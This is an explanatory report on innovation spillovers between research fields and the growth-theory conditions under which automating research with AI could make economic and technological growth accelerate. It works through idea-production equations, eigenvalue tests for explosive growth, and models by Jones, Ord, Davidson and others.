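# Innovation spillovers between sectors and whether automation leads to accelerating growth

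## What spillovers are and when growth accelerates

An innovation spillover occurs when research in one place affects people or firms elsewhere. Work on spillovers between sectors usually focuses on how progress in one field changes the rate of progress in another. AI has made the subject topical because AI software helps engineers design computer chips, better chips run more AI, and the income from both pays for more of each. If machines take over enough of the research, feedback loops like this might make growth accelerate even without faster population growth. Whether they would depends on a few quantities that growth economists defined long before any AI system could do research.

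### Ideas as shared goods

Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't get in the way of another's, as it does with most goods, which are rival. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) uses the design of a computer chip as an example. A second factory needs its own building, materials and workers, but it can use the same design. Doubling the physical inputs therefore doubles the output of chips, and doubling both the physical inputs and the stock of knowledge more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

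Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for machines it depends on the number per worker. Nonrivalry also lets knowledge spread between fields, since a chip designer can use an algorithm from mathematics while mathematicians continue to use it.

### The equation for producing ideas

Most of the modelling in this area starts from one equation:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of a technology, for instance the number of computations that a dollar buys. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the flow of new ideas, the amount by which A rises per unit of time. R is research effort, which may come from people, machines or both. (Economists normally put a constant in front to fix the units.)

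The exponent λ, the parallelization penalty, is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when research effort rises by 1%. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. In practice, some researchers duplicate or obstruct each other's work, which pushes λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by only about 41%.

The other parameter, β, describes how fast ideas become harder to find as the field advances. Two forces work against each other here. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, the "standing on shoulders" effect, but researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, much as anglers deplete a pond. The exponent 1−β is the net result. At β = 1 the two cancel, and a given team adds the same absolute amount of knowledge every year however much exists already. Between 0 and 1, past knowledge does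 help, though less than proportionally. (Jones writes the whole exponent as φ, which is easy to confuse with the φ of spillovers between fields.)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ · A^(−β). If research effort is fixed, the sign of β determines whether growth slows, stays constant or accelerates as A rises. Each case in the table starts at A = 1 with growth of 2% a year.

| β | Growth rate when A is 1, 2, 4 and 8 | Years for the first, second and third doubling | Kind of growth |
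|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% | 25, 12.5, 6.25 | Hyperbolic |
| 0 | 2% throughout | 34.7 each | Exponential |
| 1 | 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% | 50, 100, 200 | Slowing |

In the top row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so any number of doublings takes less than 50 years in total. A therefore passes every finite level before year 50, which is called hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth also has no ceiling, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the bottom row, the technology keeps improving forever, but at an ever smaller percentage rate.

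It would be a mistake to take the infinity literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone working on these models believes it will be reached. He compares the hyperbola to an exponential that turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve. The hyperbola may likewise describe a real process well for a short time and over many orders of magnitude of capability, then stop fitting as the process nears some limit.

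Ord also shows that growth can accelerate forever without being hyperbolic. If dA/dt equals A · log(A), the growth rate rises without bound, yet A is finite at every date. The standard equation excludes this case, because with constant exponents any lasting acceleration is hyperbolic. In Ord's physical interpretation, A can become infinite at a finite date only if the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, say, that cannot happen, however large the improvements.

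"Explosive growth" is also used more loosely to mean growth above a threshold rate. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists Tom Davidson's 2021 definition, growth of world output above 30% a year, and William Nordhaus's use of "Singularity" for growth above 20%. Hyperbolic growth is defined by how the growth rate changes over time, so it can begin at an ordinary 2%, as the top row of the table shows.

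### Why human research does not speed itself up

Early models of research-driven growth, including Paul Romer's 1990 model, in effect assumed β = 0. The growth rate then depends on the number of researchers, so growth should accelerate as that number rises. By the 1990s, the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, with no matching rise in growth. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that time-series evidence from industrialized economies contradicted the prediction, and proposed a modified model in which the long-run growth rate depends on quantities such as population growth.

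When β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises unless research effort also rises. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the technology's growth rate must equal λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, the technology improves by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows towards zero. Moving a larger share of the workforce into research raises the level of income but not the long-run growth rate, because the share cannot rise forever. Long-run growth therefore depends on population growth.

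For most of history, higher output led to a larger population. More food supported more people, some of whom found better ways to farm. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, estimates that the human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, and that the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, reaching 6.4 billion in 2000. Michael Kremer modelled this pattern in 1993 with equations that, as Ord recounts, give hyperbolic growth of both population and productivity.

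Women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, according to a later abstract by Jones reprinted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, so higher income there no longer leads to more researchers in the next generation. But an economy with more output can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI system on them, and better software gets more work out of the chips it already has.

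### When the technology supplies the effort

Ord sets out the simplest version of this. Let AI do all the research, let C be the amount of computing power, and let A measure how efficiently the software uses it. Total research effort is then C · A. Putting that in place of R gives

dA/dt = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1, which means λ greater than β. For positive β, that is the same as r = λ/β greater than 1. (If β is zero or negative, growth accelerates for any positive λ. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, so his values of r are not comparable with ratios of λ to β.)

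Hypothetical values show how much the test has changed. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.5. After the technology improves 32-fold, its growth rate falls to a quarter of the initial rate with a fixed staff of human researchers, but doubles if AI supplies the research effort. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, but the AI research force has grown 32-fold along with the technology. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and the same improvement cuts the growth rate to a sixteenth with the fixed staff and to a half with AI. The feedback loop still helps a great deal, but it is too weak to keep growth from slowing.

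In Forethought's note, whether growth accelerates depends on r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative inputs double. In its example, 200 units of input produce 20 of output, and reinvesting a tenth of the output makes inputs grow by 1%. If 400 units of input then produced 40 of output, inputs would still grow by 1%. If they produced 80, inputs would grow by 2%, and by 4% after the next doubling. The value of r varies by field, and researchers dispute it.

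Ord cautions that in this model, better software (a higher A) provides more AI labour from the same computers but doesn't make each AI researcher more intelligent. He calls the outcome an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. How to model that remains an open problem.

### Good's claim and the correction

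The idea that self-improvement must become explosive is much older than this arithmetic. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Cunningham).

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his argument establishes that the self-improvement loop exists but not that it makes growth explode. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones that first circulated in 2017, models the self-improving machine as dA/dt = A^(1+x), where x stands for the chapter's φ. When AI supplies its own research effort, x corresponds to λ−β. Growth explodes only if x is positive. It is exponential if x is zero and slows if x is negative.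 If A starts at 1, the explosion happens at time 1/x, so an x of 0.1 puts it 10 units of time away and an x of 0.01 puts it 100 away.

In 2010, David Chalmers came close to supplying the missing premise with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim about returns, and it could be false.

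AI might change β itself. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is the burden of knowledge, because a person has to learn more and more before reaching the frontier of a field. An AI that can take in a much greater share of existing knowledge may escape that. The other is that the easy discoveries have already been made, which affects AI as much as people. They compare research to fishing and write that AI "would not change what is in the pond". If they are right, a β estimated from human research overstates the difficulty that AI would face, by an unknown amount.

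Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same correction to Good and add a second way for the explosion to fail, in which an input that AI cannot replace slows everything else. They also distinguish automatable research from self-sustaining acceleration, which are often conflated, though the first does not guarantee the second. Research is automatable when AI can do it as well as people at equal cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate keeps rising with all outside inputs held constant.

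### Four meanings of "spillover"

The discussion so far covers one technology. With several technologies, "spillover" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

- A **direct knowledge spillover** occurs when discoveries in one field make researchers in another more productive. Its strength, φ, is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas in one field rises when the stock of knowledge in another rises by 1%, with research inputs unchanged. If φ is 0.2, doubling what physicists know raises the flow of ideas in chip design by about 15%, with the same engineers and the same computers.
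- An **AI-mediated spillover** runs through research effort. Better chips run more AI systems, and those systems do research in, say, drug design. The drug researchers need not learn anything about chips. In the equation this effect enters through R, and its size depends on how much of the research AI performs.
- **Investment feedback** runs through income. Better technology raises output, and people spend part of the extra output on more machines and more research.
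- The **gap between social and private returns** is what many econometricians mean by the word: the difference between what a piece of research is worth to everybody and what the firm that paid for it earns.

Jones's 2004 survey helps explain why this gap between social and private returns is to be expected. Under perfect competition, paying workers and machines the full value of what each adds uses up all of a firm's output, leaving nothing to pay for ideas. Anyone who earns a living from ideas therefore needs some market power, and generally collects only part of their value. The rest may go to patients as cheaper medicine, which doesn't speed up anyone's research, so a large gap is compatible with a φ of zero. φ may also be high with no gap, as when one company's software and chip groups learn from each other and the same owner collects both gains.

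### Why the loop has to close

Suppose that materials science advances by 3% a year and that each 1% advance adds 0.5% to the flow of ideas in battery research, where the number of researchers is fixed and β is 1. Battery progress would fade without the spillover, but with it settles at a steady 1.5% a year. This strong spillover permanently raises battery growth but doesn't produce lasting acceleration, because advances in batteries don't feed back into materials science. Only a feedback loop can sustain acceleration. Battery progress could still accelerate if materials science did, but only if materials science had a strong enough loop of its own.

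Cunningham and colleagues measure such loops by drawing each influence as an arrow with an elasticity, the percentage change at the arrow's head for a 1% change at its tail. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Where several loops feed the same technology, their strengths add up, and acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. Ord's case has two loops: existing knowledge affects new discoveries directly, with strength 1−β, and also increases the number of AI researchers, which contributes λ. The total exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. When several technologies accumulate at once, the test becomes a condition on the whole network, but loops that are too weak individually can still sustain acceleration together.

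Investment can also create a feedback loop if machines can do the research. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do all of it, λ is 1, and society saves a constant share of its income to build more machines. New ideas raise income, which pays for more machines, which produce more ideas. Both the technology and the stock of machines grow at rising rates and reach infinity at a finite date, provided β is below 1. If every research task needed a person, the extra income could still pay for more machines, but they would do none of the research.

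## Growth theory with several research sectors

The equation for producing ideas extends to two fields with one extra term in each. Let S be the level of software and H the level of hardware:

dS/dt = R_S^λS · S^(1−βS) · H^φS

dH/dt = R_H^λH · H^(1−βH) · S^φH

Here φS is the strength of the spillover from hardware to software, and φH is the strength of the spillover from software to hardware. Better design programs help chip engineers, and new kinds of chip make previously impractical algorithms usable. For now, suppose that people do all the research, the number of researchers stays the same, and both values of β are positive, so progress in either field alone would slow down.

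### The condition for explosion

Write gS and gH for the growth rates of software and hardware. Dividing each equation by its own technology and asking how the result changes over time gives the percentage rate at which each growth rate rises or falls:

- for software, φS·gH − βS·gS
- for hardware, φH·gS − βH·gH

Hardware progress raises software's growth rate, while software's own progress lowers it by using up the easy ideas. The same happens in hardware with the roles reversed.

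Software growth therefore rises only if gH/gS is greater than βS/φS, and hardware growth rises only if gH/gS is less than φH/βH. In words, hardware has to advance fast enough to keep software research going, but not so fast that it outruns the help it gets from software. Some ratio satisfies both requirements only if βS/φS is less than φH/βH, or

βS · βH < φS · φH

The economy also moves to such a ratio by itself. If hardware grows too fast relative to software, diminishing returns slow hardware down while its spillover speeds software up, and the ratio gH/gS settles at (βS + φH)/(βH + φS). From then on, both growth rates rise if the condition holds and fall if it doesn't. If they rise, each increases at a rate proportional to its own square, so growth is hyperbolic.

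The condition doesn't depend on λ or the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers in both fields would speed up progress, but it couldn't change slowing growth into explosive growth.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition of this kind for a network of fields, with automation and investment included. The condition is easiest to understand with two fields.

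### A worked example

In this example, βS = 1 and βH = 0.2, so their product is 0.2 and ideas get harder to find much faster in software than in hardware. Spillovers are equally strong in both directions, and software starts at 10% growth a year with hardware already at its settled ratio.

| φS and φH | φS·φH | Settled gH/gS | Apparent β of software | Software's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
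| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1 | Halves in 10 years |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 2.6 | 0.22 | Halves in 45 years |
| 0.447 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | Stays at 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.1 | −0.07 | Doubles in 70 years, infinite after 140 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.8 | −0.44 | Doubles in 11 years, infinite after 23 |

The fourth column is the β that a statistician would estimate by studying software alone. With both spillovers at 0.3, software ideas still get harder to find at the full rate of β = 1, but the steady contribution from hardware hides most of this effect in the estimate. Past the threshold, the apparent β turns negative, which would lead to hyperbolic growth in a model with a single technology.

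At 0.5, growth explodes, but it accelerates very slowly at first. Software has to improve about 16,000-fold before its growth rate doubles. A system just over the threshold could look like ordinary exponential growth for decades, so the condition alone can't be used to predict when growth would explode.

Because the spillovers in the two directions are multiplied together, their effect depends on how equal they are as well as on their total. For a total of 0.6, spillovers of 0.3 and 0.3 give a product of 0.09, while 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.05, and 0.6 and 0 give 0.

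### Adding up the rounds of feedback

Now let the research staffs grow. If the system is below the threshold, both technologies settle at constant growth rates. The steady rate for software is

gS = rS·nS + (φS/βS)·gH

where nS is the growth rate of software research effort and rS is the returns to research, λS/βS. The equation for hardware has the same form. The first term is what software's own researchers would sustain unaided, and the second is what hardware adds.

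Suppose that each sector's research staff grows just fast enough to sustain 1% progress a year without spillovers, and that both spillovers remain at 0.3. Each percentage point of hardware growth then adds 0.3 points to software growth (0.3/1), while each point of software growth adds 1.5 points to hardware growth (0.3/0.2). Hardware gains five times as much in the long run from an equally strong spillover because its ideas get harder to find more slowly.

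| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Own researchers | 1% | 1% |
| First round of spillovers | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Second round | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Third round | 0.14% | 0.68% |
| All later rounds | 0.47% | 0.92% |
| Total | 2.36% | 4.55% |

If hardware helped software but software did not help hardware, software would grow at 1.3%. When each helps the other, every pass around the loop multiplies a contribution by 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. Adding up all the passes gives 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, which raises software growth to 2.36%.

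When both spillovers are 0.5, each pass around the loop multiplies a contribution by 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The contributions keep growing, so their sum has no finite value and there is no steady growth rate.

The same kind of sum appears in input-output analysis. Making steel takes coal, mining the coal takes steel, and so on, but the total requirement is finite if each round is smaller than the last. The table of totals is called the Leontief inverse, after Wassily Leontief, who developed the method. Here it gives the long-run effect of each field's own research on every field. One extra percentage point of growth from software's researchers eventually adds 1.8 points to software growth and 2.7 to hardware growth.

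### Many fields at once

With more than two fields, each one gets a term for every other field that helps it:

dA_i/dt = R_i^λi · A_i^(1−βi) · (product over the other fields j of A_j^φij)

The ratios φij/βi form a square matrix M, with a row for each field that receives help and a column for each field that gives it. The Leontief inverse is I + M + M² + M³ + …, where the identity matrix I represents each field's own contribution, M adds the first round of spillovers, and M² adds the second.

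The rounds shrink if the largest eigenvalue of M is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. When the fields' growth rates are in the right proportions, applying M once multiplies them all by this eigenvalue. Proposition 1 of Davidson and colleagues uses it as the test for explosive growth. For software and hardware, it is the square root of φSφH/(βSβH), because growth in one field takes two rounds to feed back to that field through the other. In the example, the eigenvalue is 0.67 with spillovers of 0.3 and 1.12 with spillovers of 0.5.

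| Largest eigenvalue | Constant research staff | Growing research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth fades towards zero | Steady growth, at rates that the Leontief inverse gives |
| Exactly 1 | Steady growth | The growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every date |
| Above 1 | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth, sooner |

The table covers the case where every field affects every other, at least indirectly. If only part of the network forms a strong enough loop, growth explodes in the fields in that loop and in any field that receives their spillovers. The other fields are unaffected.

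Weak spillovers among many fields can together make growth explode, even when no two of those fields would do so alone. Suppose that every field has β = 1 and gives every other field a spillover of 0.3. The largest eigenvalue is 0.3 with two fields and 0.9 with four. With five it is 1.2, and growth explodes.

Sorting research into finer categories can't by itself produce an explosion. Two halves of a field, each with β = 1 and a spillover of φ = 0.8 to the other, behave together like one field with β = 0.2. Splitting a field reclassifies part of its own accumulated knowledge as a spillover between its parts. Estimates of β and φ therefore depend on how research is divided into fields, and values from studies that draw the boundaries differently can't safely be combined.

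If the eigenvalue for human research had been 1 or more, growth should have accelerated as the number of researchers rose, but Jones's evidence is that it didn't. Knowledge spillovers among human researchers were evidently too weak to reach that threshold by themselves, so explosive growth would need additional feedback. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, automation and investment provide that feedback.

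### One-way spillovers

A spillover can raise growth without making it accelerate when no chain of spillovers leads back to the sector it came from, as in the battery example. In the matrix, such a spillover is an entry that is not part of any loop, so it changes neither the eigenvalues nor the threshold.

This remains true when AI supplies the research effort, as in Ord's case, where growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, software growth fades. Now suppose that mathematicians never use software, that they make progress of 2% a year, and that each 1% of progress adds 0.3% to the flow of software ideas. Software growth then settles at 3% a year instead of fading, because the boost from mathematics, 0.3 × 2%, offsets the drag of (0.8 − 0.6) × 3%. But λ would still have to exceed 0.8 for software to explode, just as it would without the mathematicians.

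If mathematicians start using AI systems to find proofs, advances in software can feed back into software through mathematics as well as directly, which lowers the threshold for explosive growth. Evidence that one field benefits from another is therefore not enough to show that the explosion condition is met, because the condition also depends on spillovers in the other direction. For example, a study might correctly find that most progress in software came from better hardware, but still leave open whether the two together can accelerate, since that also depends on how much software improves hardware.

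### General purpose technologies

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a two-way relationship between sectors in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Their examples of general purpose technologies include the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Many sectors use each of these, and each has a lot of room for improvement. Improving one makes research in the sectors that use it more productive, which they call innovational complementarity. In this report's notation, this is a positive φ from one field to many.

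In the other direction, carmakers influence chip research through demand. When they find new uses for chips, they buy more of them, which gives chipmakers a stronger reason to improve the chips. Chip companies then pay for more research, so the effect enters through R. It doesn't make a chip engineer with a given budget more productive, as φH would.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used the model to study incentives. A chipmaker that ignores the benefits to carmakers does too little research, and so do carmakers that ignore the benefits to chipmakers and to each other. As a result, there is too little innovation, and it arrives too late. Their theory explains why coordination between sectors might be valuable, but it doesn't give a threshold for accelerating growth.

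### Why steady growth is a special case

Growth theorists in the 1990s were mostly looking for steady growth, since the United States and other rich countries seemed to have it. In *Non-scale Models of Economic Growth* (1999), Eicher and Turnovsky asked when an economy can grow steadily without "scale effects", meaning that its long-run growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Their framework could reproduce many existing growth models. In *Convergence in a Two-Sector Nonscale Growth Model* (1999), they worked through a case with population growth, capital and endogenous technology, in which capital and technology approach their long-run paths at very different speeds. The second sector in that model produces goods, so the links are between knowledge and output rather than between two fields of research.

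The algebra is the same, though. Steady growth in software and hardware requires

βS·gS − φS·gH = λS·nS

βH·gH − φH·gS = λH·nH

When the research staffs are constant, both right-hand sides are zero, so zero growth always solves the equations. It is the only solution unless βSβH − φSφH is exactly zero. In the example, that requires both spillovers to equal the square root of 0.2, about 0.4472. At 0.44 growth eventually fades, and at 0.45 it eventually explodes. Economists call this a knife-edge condition because nothing in the model makes the parameters satisfy it.

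When the research staffs grow, steady growth is possible whenever the spillovers are below the threshold. Above it, the equations still have a solution, but it makes no sense. With both spillovers at 0.5 and each staff growing fast enough to sustain 1% growth on its own, the formula gives software growth of −6% a year and hardware growth of −14%. Growth in both fields is actually accelerating, and the negative numbers mean only that no steady path exists. A theorist who requires steady growth will discard these parameter values early on.

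### Two kinds of research

Li (2000), in *Endogenous vs. Semi-endogenous Growth in a Two-R&D-Sector Model*, modeled two research sectors, one that invents new kinds of product and one that improves existing products. Li's 1999 draft gives the invention of the laser as an example of the first and its use in surgery as an example of the second.

Other economists had already used these two sectors to answer Jones. In their models, a growing population invents a growing number of products, so the number of researchers per product stays constant and can keep quality rising at a constant rate. *Growth and scale effects* (Li, 2002) reduces these models to a simple form in which quality grows at the rate of population growth multiplied by the ratio of quality researchers to inventors. If population grows by 1% a year and three quarters of researchers work on quality, quality rises by 3% a year. If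 the government raises that share to four fifths, quality permanently grows by 4% a year. Policy can therefore change long-run growth, which it could not do in Jones's model.

Li objected that these models allow little or no spillover between the two kinds of research. Let V be the number of products and Q their quality, and take this illustrative case:

growth of V = inventors ÷ (V^0.6 · Q^0.4)

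growth of Q = quality researchers ÷ (V^0.4 · Q^0.6)

If both groups of researchers grow with the population at 1% a year, growth is steady only when each denominator also grows at 1%. That means 0.6·gV + 0.4·gQ = 1% and 0.4·gV + 0.6·gQ = 1%, and the only solution is 1% for both. Moving researchers from one group to the other changes the number and quality of products, but not the long-run growth rate of either.

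If the two denominators were identical, there would be only one equation for the two growth rates. Growth of 1% in both V and Q would satisfy it, and so would 0.5% in V and 1.75% in Q, so the division of researchers would determine which occurs. Policy can affect long-run growth only in this case, which requires two coincidences, that the exponents on V match across the denominators and that the exponents on Q do too. The earlier models met both conditions by having only V in each denominator.

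Even when policy can affect long-run growth, it has to favour one kind of research to do so. In Li's 1999 draft, subsidising one kind of research speeds it up and slows down the other, while subsidising both equally has no effect on long-run growth.

Li extends the argument to any number of fields. Products have many qualities that researchers can improve separately, such as a computer's chips, memory and screen. With k fields, at least k coincidences are necessary. Li warns against taking the result as final, because firms can influence the spillovers by spending money on learning from others. The coincidences would be less remarkable if economic forces pushed the exponents towards the required values, but Li leaves open whether such forces exist.

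The cross-effects in the example are negative, as they often are in Li's equations. Each new product has to match the quality of existing ones, so inventing gets harder as quality rises. Each invention also gives the researchers who improve quality more products to cover. If these effects outweigh what the two groups learn from each other, φ is negative. Davidson and colleagues assume that progress in one field helps research in others, which fits chip design and software but need not hold everywhere.

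Negative effects can also make a steady path unstable. If the exponents are swapped, V and Q each hold the other back more than themselves. Growth of 1% in both is still a solution, but if V gets slightly ahead, it slows Q more than it slows itself, and the gap widens. With fixed shares of researchers, V ends up growing at 2.5% a year while improvement in quality dies out. Showing that a steady path exists therefore doesn't show that an economy would follow it. *Technological Spillovers and Patterns of Growth with Sector-Specific R&D* (Doi and Mino, 2004) likewise finds that the pattern of growth in a two-sector model is sensitive to how spillovers are specified and to consumers' preferences.

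### The constant-returns assumption

Later models have many more fields, with a separate spillover for each pair. They usually assume constant returns to knowledge, meaning that if the stock of knowledge doubled in every field, the same researchers would produce twice as many new ideas. Ernest Liu and Song Ma make this assumption in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2021), a paper on how best to divide research spending among fields.

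In the equations above, constant returns mean that the spillovers into each field add up to that field's own β. Every row of the matrix M then sums to 1, and a non-negative matrix whose rows all sum to 1 has a largest eigenvalue of 1. With βS = 1 and βH = 0.2, constant returns require φS = 1 and φH = 0.2, so φSφH and βSβH both equal 0.2.

This has two practical advantages. First, a fixed number of researchers can then sustain steady growth, so one can use the model to compare the long-run growth rates that result from different ways of dividing them among sectors. Second, data on spillovers often come as shares. Patent citations can show what fraction of a field's outside knowledge comes from each of the other fields, and these fractions add up to 1 whether the total influence is strong or weak.

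The drawback of assuming constant returns is that the model can't be used to test for explosive growth, because the assumption already determines the answer. The assumption is also strong. If both spillovers in the example are 10% weaker than it requires, their product is 0.16 and growth fades, while if both are 10% stronger, the product is 0.24 and growth explodes. Measuring the shares more precisely doesn't help, because the outcome depends on the total.

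Without the restriction, the row totals give a rough first check, because the largest eigenvalue lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Growth can't explode if the total spillover into every field is less than that field's β, and it must explode if the total is greater than β in every field. Often the total is below β in some fields and above it in others, as in the example with both spillovers at 0.3, where the row totals are 0.3 for software and 1.5 for hardware. The outcome then depends on the pattern of links, particularly on whether the fields with low β also have large spillovers into the others.

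### Laboratories instead of fields

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, September 2026) applies similar mathematics to organizations. Each AI laboratory uses its systems to help develop their successors. Burtsev assigns each laboratory a reproduction number, similar to that of an epidemic. This number is how strongly a small gain in capability raises later research productivity, divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. It includes only gains that survive testing and training and reach the next system. If AI does all the research in a single field with constant λ and β, the number equals r, the ratio of λ to β.

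Laboratories also learn from each other, through publications, shared software and people changing jobs. Burtsev represents this with a matrix that has each laboratory's own reproduction number on the diagonal and the transfers between laboratories off the diagonal. The network amplifies small gains if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, which can happen even when every reproduction number on the diagonal is below 1. For example, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and receive 0.3 from each other, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1.

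Burtsev simulates three arrangements. In each, artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies halfway between today's capability and the limit of the current research paradigm, and superintelligence lies 80% of the way to that limit.

| Scenario | Reproduction numbers of single actors | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Leader at 1, two others below | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
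| Open ecosystem | All below 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | All below 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open ecosystem covers the last stretch fastest despite having the least research effort. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different regimes and says no direct estimates constrain it, so the years in the table aren't forecasts. The scenarios also differ in effort, delay and the pattern of transfers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

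Crossing the threshold means less in Burtsev's model than in Davidson and colleagues' model. Burtsev's test covers only whether a small gain is amplified at the current level of capability. In the simulations, progress gets harder without limit as capability nears a fixed ceiling, so every reproduction number eventually falls towards zero and acceleration stops. A breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start another round of acceleration.

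The delay also limits how fast a gain can grow, however much effort the laboratories put in. The maximum rate is the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. With a joint reproduction number of 1.15 and a delay of one year, roughly as in the global competition scenario, the maximum is 14% a year, at which a gain doubles in about five years. Ord's point that an infinite result needs ever shorter feedback loops also applies to networks.

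The result may also apply less well to rival laboratories than to different fields. In Burtsev's equations, a laboratory's progress makes further progress harder only for itself. But when laboratories work on the same problems, an idea that one finds is no longer there for the others to discover, which Aghion and colleagues compare to fishing in the same pond. The others can benefit from copying the idea, but they have one fewer left to find. If that loss is large, Burtsev's matrix overstates how much laboratories speed each other up. This is less of a problem between chip designers and programmers, who are mostly looking for different ideas.

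## How automation joins software, hardware and the economy into one loop

Spillovers among human researchers have not been enough to make growth explode. Automation links fields in a different way. Once AI does part of the research in every field, anything that makes AI better or cheaper speeds up research in all of them. Davidson and colleagues build their baseline model around this link. The model includes four kinds of work: producing goods and services, improving AI software, improving computer hardware, and general research, which covers every other technology that raises output. People and AI systems divide the tasks in each.

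### AI labour

AI's contribution enters the model as a quantity of labour, X:

X = S · H · Q

Q is the quantity of computing hardware the economy has bought, and H is its quality, so H · Q is total computing power. S is the quality of the software, or how much useful work an AI system gets out of each computation. Doubling any of the three doubles the AI workforce. Ord, who uses the same product in his simpler case, traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000. Both wrote equations in which AI workers speed up Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computing.

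Unlike human labour, AI labour grows with income, because a richer economy can buy more computers. Before automation, the only loop of this kind in the model runs through ordinary machines, which raise output that can be invested in more machines, but diminishing returns keep that loop weak. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that summarizes the model for a wider audience, says the central change is that labour itself can now accumulate through investment.

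*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the standard growth models of AI progress for measuring research only in units of efficiency, which hides the difference between doing a task with fewer resources and being able to do it at all. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, better software counts as more AI workers, and new abilities have to be added separately, as a rise in the share of tasks that AI can perform.

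### What happens when AI takes over a task

Call that share f. The labour that goes into a sector is then

L = (people)^(1−f) · (AI labour)^f

With f = 0.2, doubling AI labour raises L by about 15%, while doubling the number of people raises it by 74%. With f = 0.8, the two percentages are swapped. Automation therefore makes L depend less on human labour, which grows with the population, and more on AI labour, which grows with output and technology.

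This formula comes from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. It is favourable to AI because it allows a large enough AI workforce to make up for any shortage of people, even in a sector where people still do most of the tasks. If the human tasks instead limit what the other tasks can contribute, the exponent on AI labour shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant.

Each research field uses its own L as research effort in the standard equation, with its own λ and β. Output is

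Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where A is the level of general technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, and 1−α is labour's share of output.

### Deriving the explosion condition

Suppose that each sector keeps a constant share of the people and of the AI labour, and that constant shares of output go into computers and ordinary capital. Progress in each research field then settles at its returns to research multiplied by the growth of its research effort. Writing g for growth rates and leaving out the part that people contribute,

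- software: gS = rS · fS · gX
- hardware: gH = rH · fH · gX
- general technology: gA = rA · fA · gX

Output takes one more step. The production equation gives gY = gA + α·gK + (1−α)·fY·gX. In the long run ordinary capital grows as fast as output, so gK can be replaced by gY. Collecting the terms in gY and dividing by 1−α gives

gY = fY · gX + gA/(1−α)

The quantity of computers also grows as fast as output. AI labour is the product of software, chip quality and the quantity of computers, so its growth rate is gS + gH + gY. Substituting everything into that sum gives gX = G · gX, plus the contribution of people, where

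G = fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α)

If G is below 1, AI labour grows at a steady rate, equal to the human contribution divided by 1 − G. If G is above 1, that formula gives a negative number and no steady path exists. Growth is then hyperbolic, so the explosion condition is

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

G is the percentage by which one pass through all the loops eventually raises AI labour for each 1% added to it. In the column's looser version, which uses money, growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output.

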